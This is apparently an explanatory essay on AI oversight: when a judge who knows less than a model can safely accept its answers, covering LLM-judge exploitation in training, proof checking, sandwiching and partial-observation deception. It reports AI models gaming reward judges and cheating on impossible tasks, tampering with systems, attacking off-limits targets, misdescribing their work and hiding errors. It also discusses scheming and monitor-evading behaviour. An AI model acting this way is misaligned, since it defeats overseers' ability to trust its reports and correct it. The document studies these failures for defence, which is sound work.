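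The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, measured in accepted fakes per step. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. In these runs, the policy did not exploit any pattern whose exposure was below about 2 accepted fakes per step.

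Six further runs were a harder test, with just two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one and either the false-positive rate or the frequency predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

Overall accuracy was a poor guide to which judges were safe from exploitation. Further training raised one judge's accuracy from 93.3 to 97.9 percent. With the same starting policies on hard problems, the trained models exploited the more accurate version in all three runs and the less accurate version in one. The extra training had made the judge better at grading real attempts but also more likely to accept some of the fake ones.

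Repairing one fault at a time didn't help much either. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to block a pattern, as a developer might after discovering it. The policy still exploited the judge in all four, and exposure predicted which pattern it exploited first in three. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had originally come first, the policy began exploiting another after only 10 more training steps in one and 20 more in the other, out of 300. Exposure predicts later patterns less well. In several runs, the policy later replaced its first pattern with one that the judge accepted more readily.

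### Why hard questions are more dangerous

Lyu and colleagues ran some experiments on hard problems, which the policy solved about 17 percent of the time before training, and others on easy ones, which it solved about 76 percent of the time. All the exploitation occurred on the hard problems. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the problem set, and in seven of these pairs the policy exploited the judge only on the hard set.

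The cause lies in how the training algorithm compares answers. Lyu and colleagues used a common one called GRPO, which draws a group of answers to the same prompt (eight in this case), subtracts the group's average from each grade and divides by the spread of the grades. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer receives a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

When the judge accepts a fake on a hard problem, the other seven attempts may all be wrong and rejected. The fake is then the only rewarded answer in its group, so q is 1/8 and its weight is about 2.5. On an easy problem, five honest answers might pass along with the fake, so q is 6/8 and the weight is about 0.5. The same mistake therefore moves the policy almost five times as far on the hard problem. Lyu and colleagues measured an average difference of about 2.6 times.

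Training makes a fake less likely each time the judge rejects it, so a fake becomes more common on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. Suppose the judge accepts a fake half the time. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted roughly 20 percent of all answers on the hard problems, so the policy does better by producing the fake than by trying to solve the problem. On the easy problems they accepted more than 60 percent, so the policy does better by answering honestly.

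The danger of adjudicating a question during training depends on how often the judge accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, how often the policy produces that kind of answer, and how rarely honest work succeeds. A low chance of success already counted against the judge in the decision rule, and it does more damage in training because each mistaken acceptance then has a larger effect on what the policy learns.

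Difficulty is also a warning sign that an overseer can sometimes detect without ground truth. If a policy has just started training and the judge rejects nearly all its answers to a question, the few it accepts are suspect. This sign becomes less useful later in training, because a policy that has learned to fool the judge will have a high acceptance rate, just like one that has learned to solve the problem. It also fails when the judge is easily fooled from the start. In the reading task, people accepted over 40 percent of the wrong answers before training began.

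Difficulty is a reason to want a much lower false-positive rate before adjudicating, but not a reason to decline every hard question. The formula gives a lone right answer the same large weight as a lone fake, so a correct verdict teaches a policy most on the questions where it seldom succeeds.

This evidence is narrow. Lyu and colleagues trained one small model and had to plant the faulty patterns to get exploitation, since none occurred in 300 steps without planting. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, which may explain part of the contrast. Some newer judges barely have these faults. One that Lyu and colleagues checked, but didn't train against, accepted only two of the patterns, on at most 1.5 percent of problems.

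A more basic limit of this evidence is that the judges were given the correct answer, so their errors didn't come from knowing less than the policy. A judge without the answer would have further blind spots, and nobody could list them in advance as clearly as the fourteen known patterns. The reasoning about exposure should still apply to those blind spots, but exposure would be much harder to measure.

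### Tasks with no honest solution

In the extreme case, a task can't be done within the rules, so a policy can earn credit for success only if the judge makes a mistake. The policy could instead report that the task is impossible, but this earns nothing unless the judge rewards it. Developers now test models on impossible tasks and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

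Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes computer-use training tasks that stopped the model at a login screen without giving it a password. Some of these tasks rewarded the model for guessing one. Anthropic then built a separate test with other tasks of this type, and every recent Claude model tried to guess or find credentials every time. In about 20 percent of attempts, Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the system in more serious ways. An audit found that around half of the computer-use training environments either rewarded such behaviour or left an opening for it, and Anthropic withdrew them from future training runs. Its earlier checks had missed the openings partly because they used older models that couldn't find them.

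The rates are lower in coding, though far from zero. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated 37.5 percent of the time on impossible coding problems, and 20 percent of the time when the instructions told it not to cheat. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45 percent without that instruction and 37.5 percent with it.

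OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the sharpest contrast between successive models. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark, some of which may have been impossible, and deliberately made the answers easier to get by attacking a system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 percent of its attempts. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly 1.3 percent of the time.

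That is a large improvement, but Astra often considered in its written reasoning whether the task was impossible on purpose, so it may have behaved well because it suspected a test. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a different simulation, in which Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra still took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

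Cheating of this kind matters most to an overseer when the model also conceals it. OpenAI found that Astra misdescribed its work about a quarter as often as Sol on coding tasks chosen to tempt models into false reports. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, Astra failed to mention the problem about a tenth as often as Sol. In 0.18 percent of Anthropic's training episodes, Mythos 5.1's final report clearly contradicted what it had done, compared with 0.59 percent for Opus 4.6 in the same environments.

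Anthropic also reports that, in a set of environments shared by several recent models, each model tried to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task in roughly 20 to 28 percent of episodes. In a large group of coding environments, cheating earned a reward in only about 0.06 percent of Mythos 5.1's episodes. Because the environments differ, the ratio of these figures isn't a false-positive rate, but they suggest that attempts are common and that the graders stop most of them. When attempts are this common, exposure stays low only if the graders very rarely reward them. An older Claude model did the counting and would have missed any cheating it didn't recognise.

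A test of a newer model shows how easily a reviewer can miss cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice describes running Claude Fable 5.2 through tasks that tempt models to cheat. It cheated about 10 percent of the time on average, against about 30 percent for the next best model, Opus 5.5. In one task, the rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. These are quick and tentative results. When peralice first skimmed the attempts that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's account of its work was so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the grader was right and that the numbers in the code differed from those the model had reported.

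## Which questions can be checked without the AI's knowledge?

In peralice's test, someone discredited the model's convincing account by comparing the numbers it had reported with those in its code. The comparison took patience but required none of the model's knowledge. An overseer can safely judge questions like this, even about work it could never have done itself.

### Checking and finding

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. Finding them by hand means trying one divisor after another. But if an AI answers "83 and 97", a single multiplication confirms it. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, yet anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits in its 27 rows, columns and boxes. The checker can ignore how the AI found the answer and whether it means well.

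The decision rule for accepting answers shows why this is safe. If no wrong answer can pass a check, the false-positive rate f is 0, and following the check is worth p·s·G per question, minus the resources used to run it. The expected loss from accepting wrong answers is zero, however often the AI is wrong and however much harm an error would do. Repeated tries are also safe, because an AI that submits a thousand guesses at the factors can only get a correct one accepted.

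This guarantee applies only when the overseer accepts an answer. An AI's failure to find factors of a number doesn't prove that the number is prime. The check must also match the question. An overseer who checks a completed sudoku for repeated digits but doesn't compare it with the digits printed in the puzzle would accept the solution to a different sudoku.

People who call a question "checkable" may mean that it has a clear criterion of success, that checking an answer takes little effort, or that no wrong answer can pass the check. Computer scientists call a check with this last property "sound". Many questions have one of these properties but lack another.

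| Question | Clear criterion? | Cheap check? | Can a wrong answer pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these numbers multiply to 8,051? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is this the shortest route through 200 towns? | Yes | None known in general | No, if the check rules out every other route |
| Does this program work on every input? | Yes | Yes, with a few tests | Yes |
| Is there a bus in this picture? | Hard to write down | Yes, by looking | Rarely |

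For an overseer, soundness matters most. An overseer that lacks the resources to run a check knows this and can decline to adjudicate. But when a check is unsound, the overseer can't tell from a pass whether the answer is right. The tests in Iyengar's comparison were clear and took few resources to run, yet many wrong programs passed them.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics now has the strongest checks of any difficult subject. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program confirms that every step follows from the rules. Finding a proof can be far harder than checking it this way. OpenAI needed 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The company then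 put a Lean version in a public repository, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, so anyone with a suitable computer can check it without trusting OpenAI. Quanta Magazine wrote that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

OpenAI's next famous proof showed how much a proof checker can't settle. On 26 October 2026 the company announced that its models had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions, meaning that this part of particle physics is mathematically well defined. At first only five physicists could read the proof, including a Nobel laureate and an author of the problem's official statement (Lausson, 2026, *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique*). The written version was 1,147 pages long.

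In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described their task in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* as checking that the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the code agreed with the written argument. The five spent their first weeks on these checks rather than looking for a faulty step, and by 25 November they had finished with the first submission. They wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem it proves is the one announced.

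The committee at first found the formal theorem "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI's models had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The proof was valid, but its conclusion did not rule out the possibility that the models had constructed a different theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which proof checkers do not test for.

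Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives an example of a formal statement that differs from what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and an author might write it in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. This mistake does little damage, because Lean will reject any attempt to prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof. If a developer rewards a policy for proofs that pass and lets it write its own statements, training will favour easy statements. The overseer, or someone it trusts, should therefore write the statement or at least read it closely.

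Reading a formal statement can be a large job. The mathematical objects in a research theorem often have no definition yet in Lean's trusted library, so whoever writes the statement must define them first. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its theorem means. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the part that defines the "sporadic" groups, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it. The proof is fair evidence against random slips, because most of them would probably make such an intricate theorem false. It is weaker evidence against slips that make the theorem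 easier to prove, because keeping only finished proofs would favour those slips.

The Lean code released with a paper sometimes omits the main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and the post's author has no reason to expect the remaining files to fail inspection. But a manager who hears only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves its main theorem.

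Checking a proof by machine can also take a lot of computing power, and the checker can have bugs. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it produced 13 million lines of code. A blogger who tried to check them ran out of memory and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean, the proof checker, has had a soundness bug that could in principle let a false theorem through. Still, errors in a machine-checked proof can occur in only a few known places, and most are in definitions that an expert can inspect without understanding the proof.

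### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Most work can't be checked by a tool like Lean. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) follows the alignment researcher Jan Leike in placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has succeeded. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

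Fuzziness alone is a poor reason to decline a question. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though the rule is hard to write down. Bowkis and colleagues say people also give a reliable signal on ordinary writing, another fuzzy task. They are concerned only about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Random errors tend to average out over many training examples, but a policy can learn to exploit errors that always go the same way.

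Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are mainly concerned with a plan to have AI agents do the research that makes later AI systems safe. The plan ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is not scheming. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Producing that estimate involves two tasks they consider especially hard to supervise.

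Whether a proxy measures what matters is a fuzzy question. Developers can't safely put a possibly dangerous model in charge of something important to see whether it misbehaves, so they use proxies, such as honesty evaluations or readings of its internal activity, and then decide what the results mean for its behaviour elsewhere. The score on an honesty evaluation is crisp, because a second team can rerun the code and get the same number. But rerunning the code doesn't show whether a model that scores well will also be honest when it could gain something by lying.

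The other is combining pieces of evidence that may all be wrong together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50 percent chance of scheming and passes ten tests for it, each reported in a different paper. A model that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten once in 1,024 times, so the chance that this model is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that all ten tests rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and that every model passes if the theory is wrong. A scheming model then passes all ten about 10 percent of the time, and the chance that this one is scheming is about 9 percent. A reviewer could check the ten papers one by one and find no mistake in any of them.

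According to Bowkis and colleagues, such links can arise because the agents writing the papers share training data and often the same parameters, the human reviewers share biases, and the studies share methods. Reading only the few most important papers would simplify the sum, but if an agent chooses them, the assessment depends on that agent's judgment.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human research also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval leaves the errors that people miss. This is the best supported of their reasons, because Wen and colleagues measured the effect directly in reading and programming tasks.

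The others rest more on argument. Agents may make mistakes that no person would make. In the paper's example, an agent names the file containing a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test know that it is being tested. A reviewer used to human colleagues might not think to look for that. Agents also produce far more research than people do, which rushes reviewers and adds hidden connections between results. Because the agents have a common origin, their mistakes are also more alike. Eventually, agents may offer arguments that no person can follow.

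Nobody has yet measured whether AI research that has passed human review contains more errors than comparable human research. The paper says only that it could, and it acknowledges that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. An oddly named file, for example, is easy to fix once somebody has seen it, so some of these alien mistakes may become less of a problem as reviewers gain experience.

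Scientists have usually recovered from poor judgment by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an ether carried light waves, and the field gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this works where hypotheses are easy to test, but they object that an overoptimistic safety assessment can lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone has had time to find the error.

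### Accepting only on passed checks

Some questions fall between a Lean proof and a bare opinion, and an overseer can check them in part. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets out a procedure for a person deciding whether to accept a claim from a language model. The claim stays fixed, and in each round the person chooses something to check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. Each passed check adds evidence, but the model's explanations don't, however eloquent they are. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out first.

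For a pass to count, the person must know a limit on how often a false claim could pass, whatever the model does. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that the model claims is free of conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J. A bad schedule therefore survives n such checks with probability at most

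(1 − 1/J)ⁿ

With 20 requirements, the organiser would need 59 random checks to bring the chance of missing a single error below 5 percent. Checking each requirement once would be quicker and would leave no doubt. Random checks are inefficient when an error may be in only one place.

Random checks work much better when an error anywhere shows up in many places. Suppose a model outputs C as the product of A and B, two 100 by 100 tables of numbers. Computing the product directly takes a million multiplications. Freivalds' check, which Zhang and colleagues cite, picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 30,000 multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong C passes five checks, each with a new r, with probability at most 1/32, about 3 percent.

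This limit holds for every strategy the model might use, so it is much stronger than a judge's measured false-positive rate, which can change depending on what produces the answers. But it applies to one claim at a time, so a model that can submit many different false claims may still get one through.

Zhang and colleagues also allow for human mistakes, which the usual theory of such proofs leaves out. A true claim survives only if the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in every round. If the chance of both happening is 98 percent per round, a true claim has a 90 percent chance of surviving five rounds but only a 30 percent chance of surviving 59. Adding checks rejects more true claims as well as more false ones, so an overseer with many small checks to do may end up rejecting nearly everything.

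The main difficulty is finding checks with a known limit. Zhang and colleagues assume the limits and leave each user to justify them. They ran simulations on two sets of hard exam questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, with a second language model in the person's role. The answers this verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models, but it rejected most of the wrong answers that a model had been told to defend. A language model's questions about chemistry or history have no guaranteed chance of exposing an error, so the mixed results don't count against the theory. They do suggest that the procedure offers much less without such a guarantee.

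### Certificates in place of verdicts

Another approach is to replace the judge's verdict whenever a more constrained procedure reaches one. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tried this on 300 real-world claims, each with a fixed packet of evidence. An ordinary judge read the packet and gave a verdict. Separately, two models proposed findings for and against the claim, backing each with a quotation, and a program confirmed that the quotations appeared in the evidence. Another model, the auditor, then decided what each quotation established without seeing what the proposer had used it to argue. The program derived a verdict from the findings that survived, or abstained if there were none. Each verdict reached this way, called a certificate, included its supporting quotations.

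The smallest judge, with 9 billion parameters, was right on 186 claims. The certificate procedure alone was right on only 153 to 164, because it abstained on almost half the claims. Using certificates where they were available and the small judge's verdicts elsewhere raised the total to 195. Asking the same judge five times and taking the majority gave 196 at a similar cost, so the certificates were no more accurate than repetition, though they do give a person something specific to inspect.

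Between 77 and 81 percent of the certificates were correct, so about one in five was wrong even though its quotations were genuine. The program can reliably check whether a passage contains certain words, but the auditor still had to judge whether those words supported the claim. Using a larger auditor or one from another model family did not make the certificates more reliable. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims, the judges and the certificate procedure still reached a verdict on 7 to 14 percent of claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right from memory, but nothing in the packet supported them.

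### When only part of a task can be checked

A partial check removes some errors and leaves the judge to find the rest. Suppose that of 100 answers, 60 are right, 30 rely on made-up quotations and 10 misread genuine ones. Checking the quotations removes the 30, and 60 of the remaining 70 answers, or 86 percent, are right. If a developer then uses that check as the reward, made-up quotations no longer earn any. But if the policy starts misreading real sources on those 30 questions instead, the share of right answers falls back to 60 percent, and every wrong answer will contain a verified quotation. Something similar happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two easy tests.

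An overseer can avoid this by accepting only what the check covered. For Lech's conjecture, it could accept Corollary 5.4 based on the Lean code and decline to judge the main theorem until someone formalises that too. This loses little for approvals, as long as the record states exactly what passed. Training is harder, because rewarding only the checked part gives the policy no incentive to do the rest well.

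Splitting the unchecked part into pieces may help. Bowkis and colleagues think this is worthwhile if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open whether that holds for safety research. In one of their pieces, a judge must decide how relevant a particular experiment on a test model is to whether the next model is scheming, and a human would still find that difficult. The overseer then has to put the pieces back together, and existing methods, including debate, have no good way to do this when the pieces are uncertain and their errors may be correlated.

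The decision rule should be applied separately to whatever remains, using the judge's error rates on that part alone. In the invented example after training, 60 answers are right and 40 misread their sources. If an error does five times as much harm as a success does good, the judge must be at least 3.3 times as likely to accept a correct reading as a misreading. Checking quotations perfectly does not raise that ratio.

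## How wide a knowledge gap can a judge bear?

When no sound check exists, the decision rule depends on how often the judge accepts right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Researchers can measure both rates by choosing judges who know less than the model and withholding the correct answers until the end. In experiments so far, the size of the knowledge gap has mattered less than whether the judge could look up the evidence the model cited.

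### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed such experiments and called them "sandwiching". The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to get the model to produce work as good as the more capable group could get from it. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers train a model to write short functions, and people who can't code then try to match the result. In another, the task is translation between English and French, and the less capable group barely knows one of the languages.

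In a reply under her post, Cotra agreed that no data from the experts should enter the non-experts' training process, since the method is meant for cases where no expert exists. Another commenter was doubtful, and compared the problem to drafting a contract, where the business owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law. The commenter wrote that people have had this problem for centuries and still have no good solution.

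Bowman and colleagues describe the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts question, prompt or train the model until they are convinced that it does the task reliably, and then the experts examine the result. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and try again. They hope to end up with a method that works the first time, because nobody will be able to check the result once models outperform the experts. Knowing when to stop is the hard part for the non-experts, because they have to decide without ground truth.

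### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, in which participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. Participants answered four-choice questions in two tasks. One used MMLU, a set of exam questions from school to professional level, and the other was the reading task with long stories and a five-minute limit.

| Percentage of answers right | MMLU | Stories |
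|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model with the best prompting method tried | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Bowman and colleagues found that people and a model working together beat either alone by a wide margin. The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions in each condition. They left out the best performer in each group, because those two outscored the model on their own and so didn't count as non-experts. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer would see.

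The participants were less good at recognizing when they didn't know enough to decide. When their combined vote reached 99 percent confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right 81 percent of the time on MMLU and 88 percent on the stories.

These figures are out of date, since later models do far better on exam questions of this kind. It still matters whether the people's contribution would help with a better model, and that depends on what they contributed.

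### Where the gain came from

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts. On MMLU, people who ended with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who ended with a wrong one. People did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless. But it fits a much simpler strategy, in which people answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues think this strategy explains some of the gain.

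Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone knows the answers to 30 questions in 100 and accepts whatever the model says on the other 70. If the model is right 57 percent of the time on every kind of question, the pair gets about 70 right, 13 more than the model alone. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the pair averages 96.5 right, only 1.5 more than the model alone. In both cases the person accepts every wrong answer on the 70 questions where they needed the model, a false-positive rate of 100 percent that is hidden by the good overall score.

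This can't explain the result on the stories, because nobody knows the plot of a story they haven't read. Recchia and colleagues found no link there between the length of a conversation and the accuracy of the answer. Bowman and colleagues' participants said that for this task they instead asked the model for a quotation containing the answer and then looked for it in the text. Even when the model paraphrased, it often mentioned something distinctive, such as a radium gun, that they could search for. The model was less help with questions of interpretation, such as what the story's message was, because there was nothing to look up. So the participants coped with a large information gap as long as the model could point to evidence they could recognise.

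### Questions the judges knew nothing about

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They chose these subjects so that participants would know little about them beforehand. Each question had two possible answers.

A longer 2025 version of the paper details the first experiment, in which 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. The AI's own answers, recorded beforehand, were right on exactly three of the four. The participants improved from 55 percent before talking to the AI to 71 percent afterwards, but they would have scored 75 percent by copying the recorded answers.

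Half of the participants first read two short arguments written by the AI, one for each answer. They scored 73 percent and the others 69 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But those who had read the arguments did clearly better on questions where the AI was wrong, with no matching loss where it was right. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. However, the participants who read the arguments stated less accurate probabilities overall, partly because the others trusted an AI that was usually right.

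The published counts allow a rough estimate of the two rates in the decision rule. Every participant had one question on which the AI's recorded answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got that question right. The other 120 accepted the wrong answer or stayed undecided, so f was at most 63 percent. An overall score of 71 percent then implies s was about 82 percent. The acceptance ratio is therefore only about 1.3, where 1 would mean the judges couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

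When a judge like this accepts an answer, the chance that it is right rises from 75 to about 80 percent. If an error does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the overseer should use every answer, including those the judge rejects, because 59 percent of the rejected answers are also right. If an error does more than about four times as much harm, the overseer should decline these questions. The judge is useful only between these two thresholds, where the overseer should use the answers it accepts and discard the rest.

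Even this result overstates the judges' ability. In 20 of the 72 successes, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation, and four participants seem to have given the right answer by mistake. Recchia and colleagues count 40 cases in which a participant caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Participants would have found fewer inconsistencies in a model with a consistent but mistaken view.

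### Twenty minutes of research

People had a better chance in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they gave a probability for each possible answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave their probabilities again. They then researched online for about 20 minutes before giving a final judgment. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, and the participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

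The group with the research questions scored 73 percent, and the group without them scored 74 percent. Experts later reviewed the research questions for the twelve answers GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39 percent of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many treated finding no evidence against the answer as confirmation. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, persisted even when later participants were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

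Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and scored 73 percent on average. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held the others back, but their scores suggest a missed chance to use people's own research as an independent check on the AI. If a person is right 73 percent of the time, an AI is right 75 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 62 percent of two-answer questions and be right on 89 percent of those. Real errors overlap, so their accuracy when they agree would be lower. But a judge who reads the AI's answer first can no longer give a fully independent opinion. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants noticed this and asked the model for separate facts before asking it the whole question.

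The pattern extends beyond these questions. A review of 106 earlier experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that people working with an AI typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than they were, but that the combination did better than either alone when the people were better.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

The freelancers could read everything the AI had written, but an overseer of an AI agent often sees only a summary or a log, and the agent's actions can affect its contents. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what training does in that situation.

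Let s be everything that happened in one attempt at a task, and G(s) its true value. The judge sees only a record, O(s), and several different courses of events may leave the same record. Write B(s′ | o) for the probability that the judge assigns to s′ after seeing record o. A judge who grades by expected value then gives s the grade

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

where the sum runs over all the courses of events s′ that could have happened. Training favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, which need not be the policy with the highest average G.

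In the main example, an agent has installed a driver and could now install a second program that needs it. It can stop, try the installation with error messages on, or try it with them off. The judge reads the log, which shows a successful installation whether or not the messages are on. But if the installation fails with the messages off, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped.

Suppose that success is worth 5, stopping 0, an open failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, and that the installation works 40 percent of the time. If the log does not mention the second program, the judge thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the agent hid a failure, so it grades the log 0.5 × (−6) = −3. The success value and the probabilities are invented. The agent's three options compare as follows.

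| What the agent does | True value | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | −3 |
| Tries openly | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1 | −1 |
| Tries with errors hidden | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−6) = −1.6 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−3) = 0.2 |

The judge ranks the options in exactly the wrong order. It gives the highest grade to an agent that tries and hides its errors, although this does the most harm. Stopping avoids the failure altogether but earns the lowest grade, because the judge partly suspects that an agent that stops is hiding a failure.

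A more suspicious judge doesn't solve the problem, because with these numbers stopping never gets the best grade at any level of suspicion. Hiding a failure gets a better grade than failing openly whenever the judge's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure. Here r is 1, so the threshold is five-sixths. Above it, trying openly gets the best grade, although stopping would still be better.

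Lang and colleagues call the first outcome "deceptive inflation", because the policy gains reward by making the judge overrate it. The second is "overjustification", in which the policy gives up real value so that the judge won't underrate it. They prove that when each course of events always leaves the same record, if training on the judge's grades would not select the truly best policy, the policy it does select must show at least one of these faults.

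A judge who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves would give correct grades on average. For instance, if the agent always hid its errors and never stopped early, the judge would treat every silent log as a failure. But training keeps changing the agent's behaviour, so the judge would have to keep relearning it.

Another idea is to give the training algorithm a model of what the judge sees and believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small test cases where ordinary training had chosen the wrong policy. The adjusted version found the best policy in three, though they think one of those was luck. In the fourth, the judge's feedback was compatible with more than one set of values, some of which favoured hiding errors. This kind of ambiguity can remain even when the model of the judge's beliefs is perfect.

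In the installation example, the simplest remedy is to record the error messages where the agent can't switch them off. An overseer who knows that a log leaves something out should ask for the missing information before judging, and decline to judge if it isn't available.

### Grading an answer one couldn't have given

A complete log doesn't help a judge who can't follow it. If there is also no sound way to check the answer, the judge has to rely on its own understanding.

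One common method is for the judge to work out its own answer and accept the AI's if the two match. On a question with two possible answers, a judge who is right with probability a, independently of the AI, accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate 1 − a. Its acceptance ratio is therefore

a / (1 − a)

This ratio is 19 for a judge who is right 95 percent of the time, 3 at 75 percent and only 1.2 at 55 percent. Recchia and colleagues' first group of participants were right 55 percent of the time before they talked to the AI. Afterward, their ratio was about 1.3, hardly higher than the 1.2 implied by their first answers. The conversation had mainly made them more willing to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong.

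When a question has more than two possible answers, an AI's wrong answer is less likely to match the judge's by chance. The answers will still match if the AI and the judge make the same mistake, which may happen often if both are models trained on similar data.

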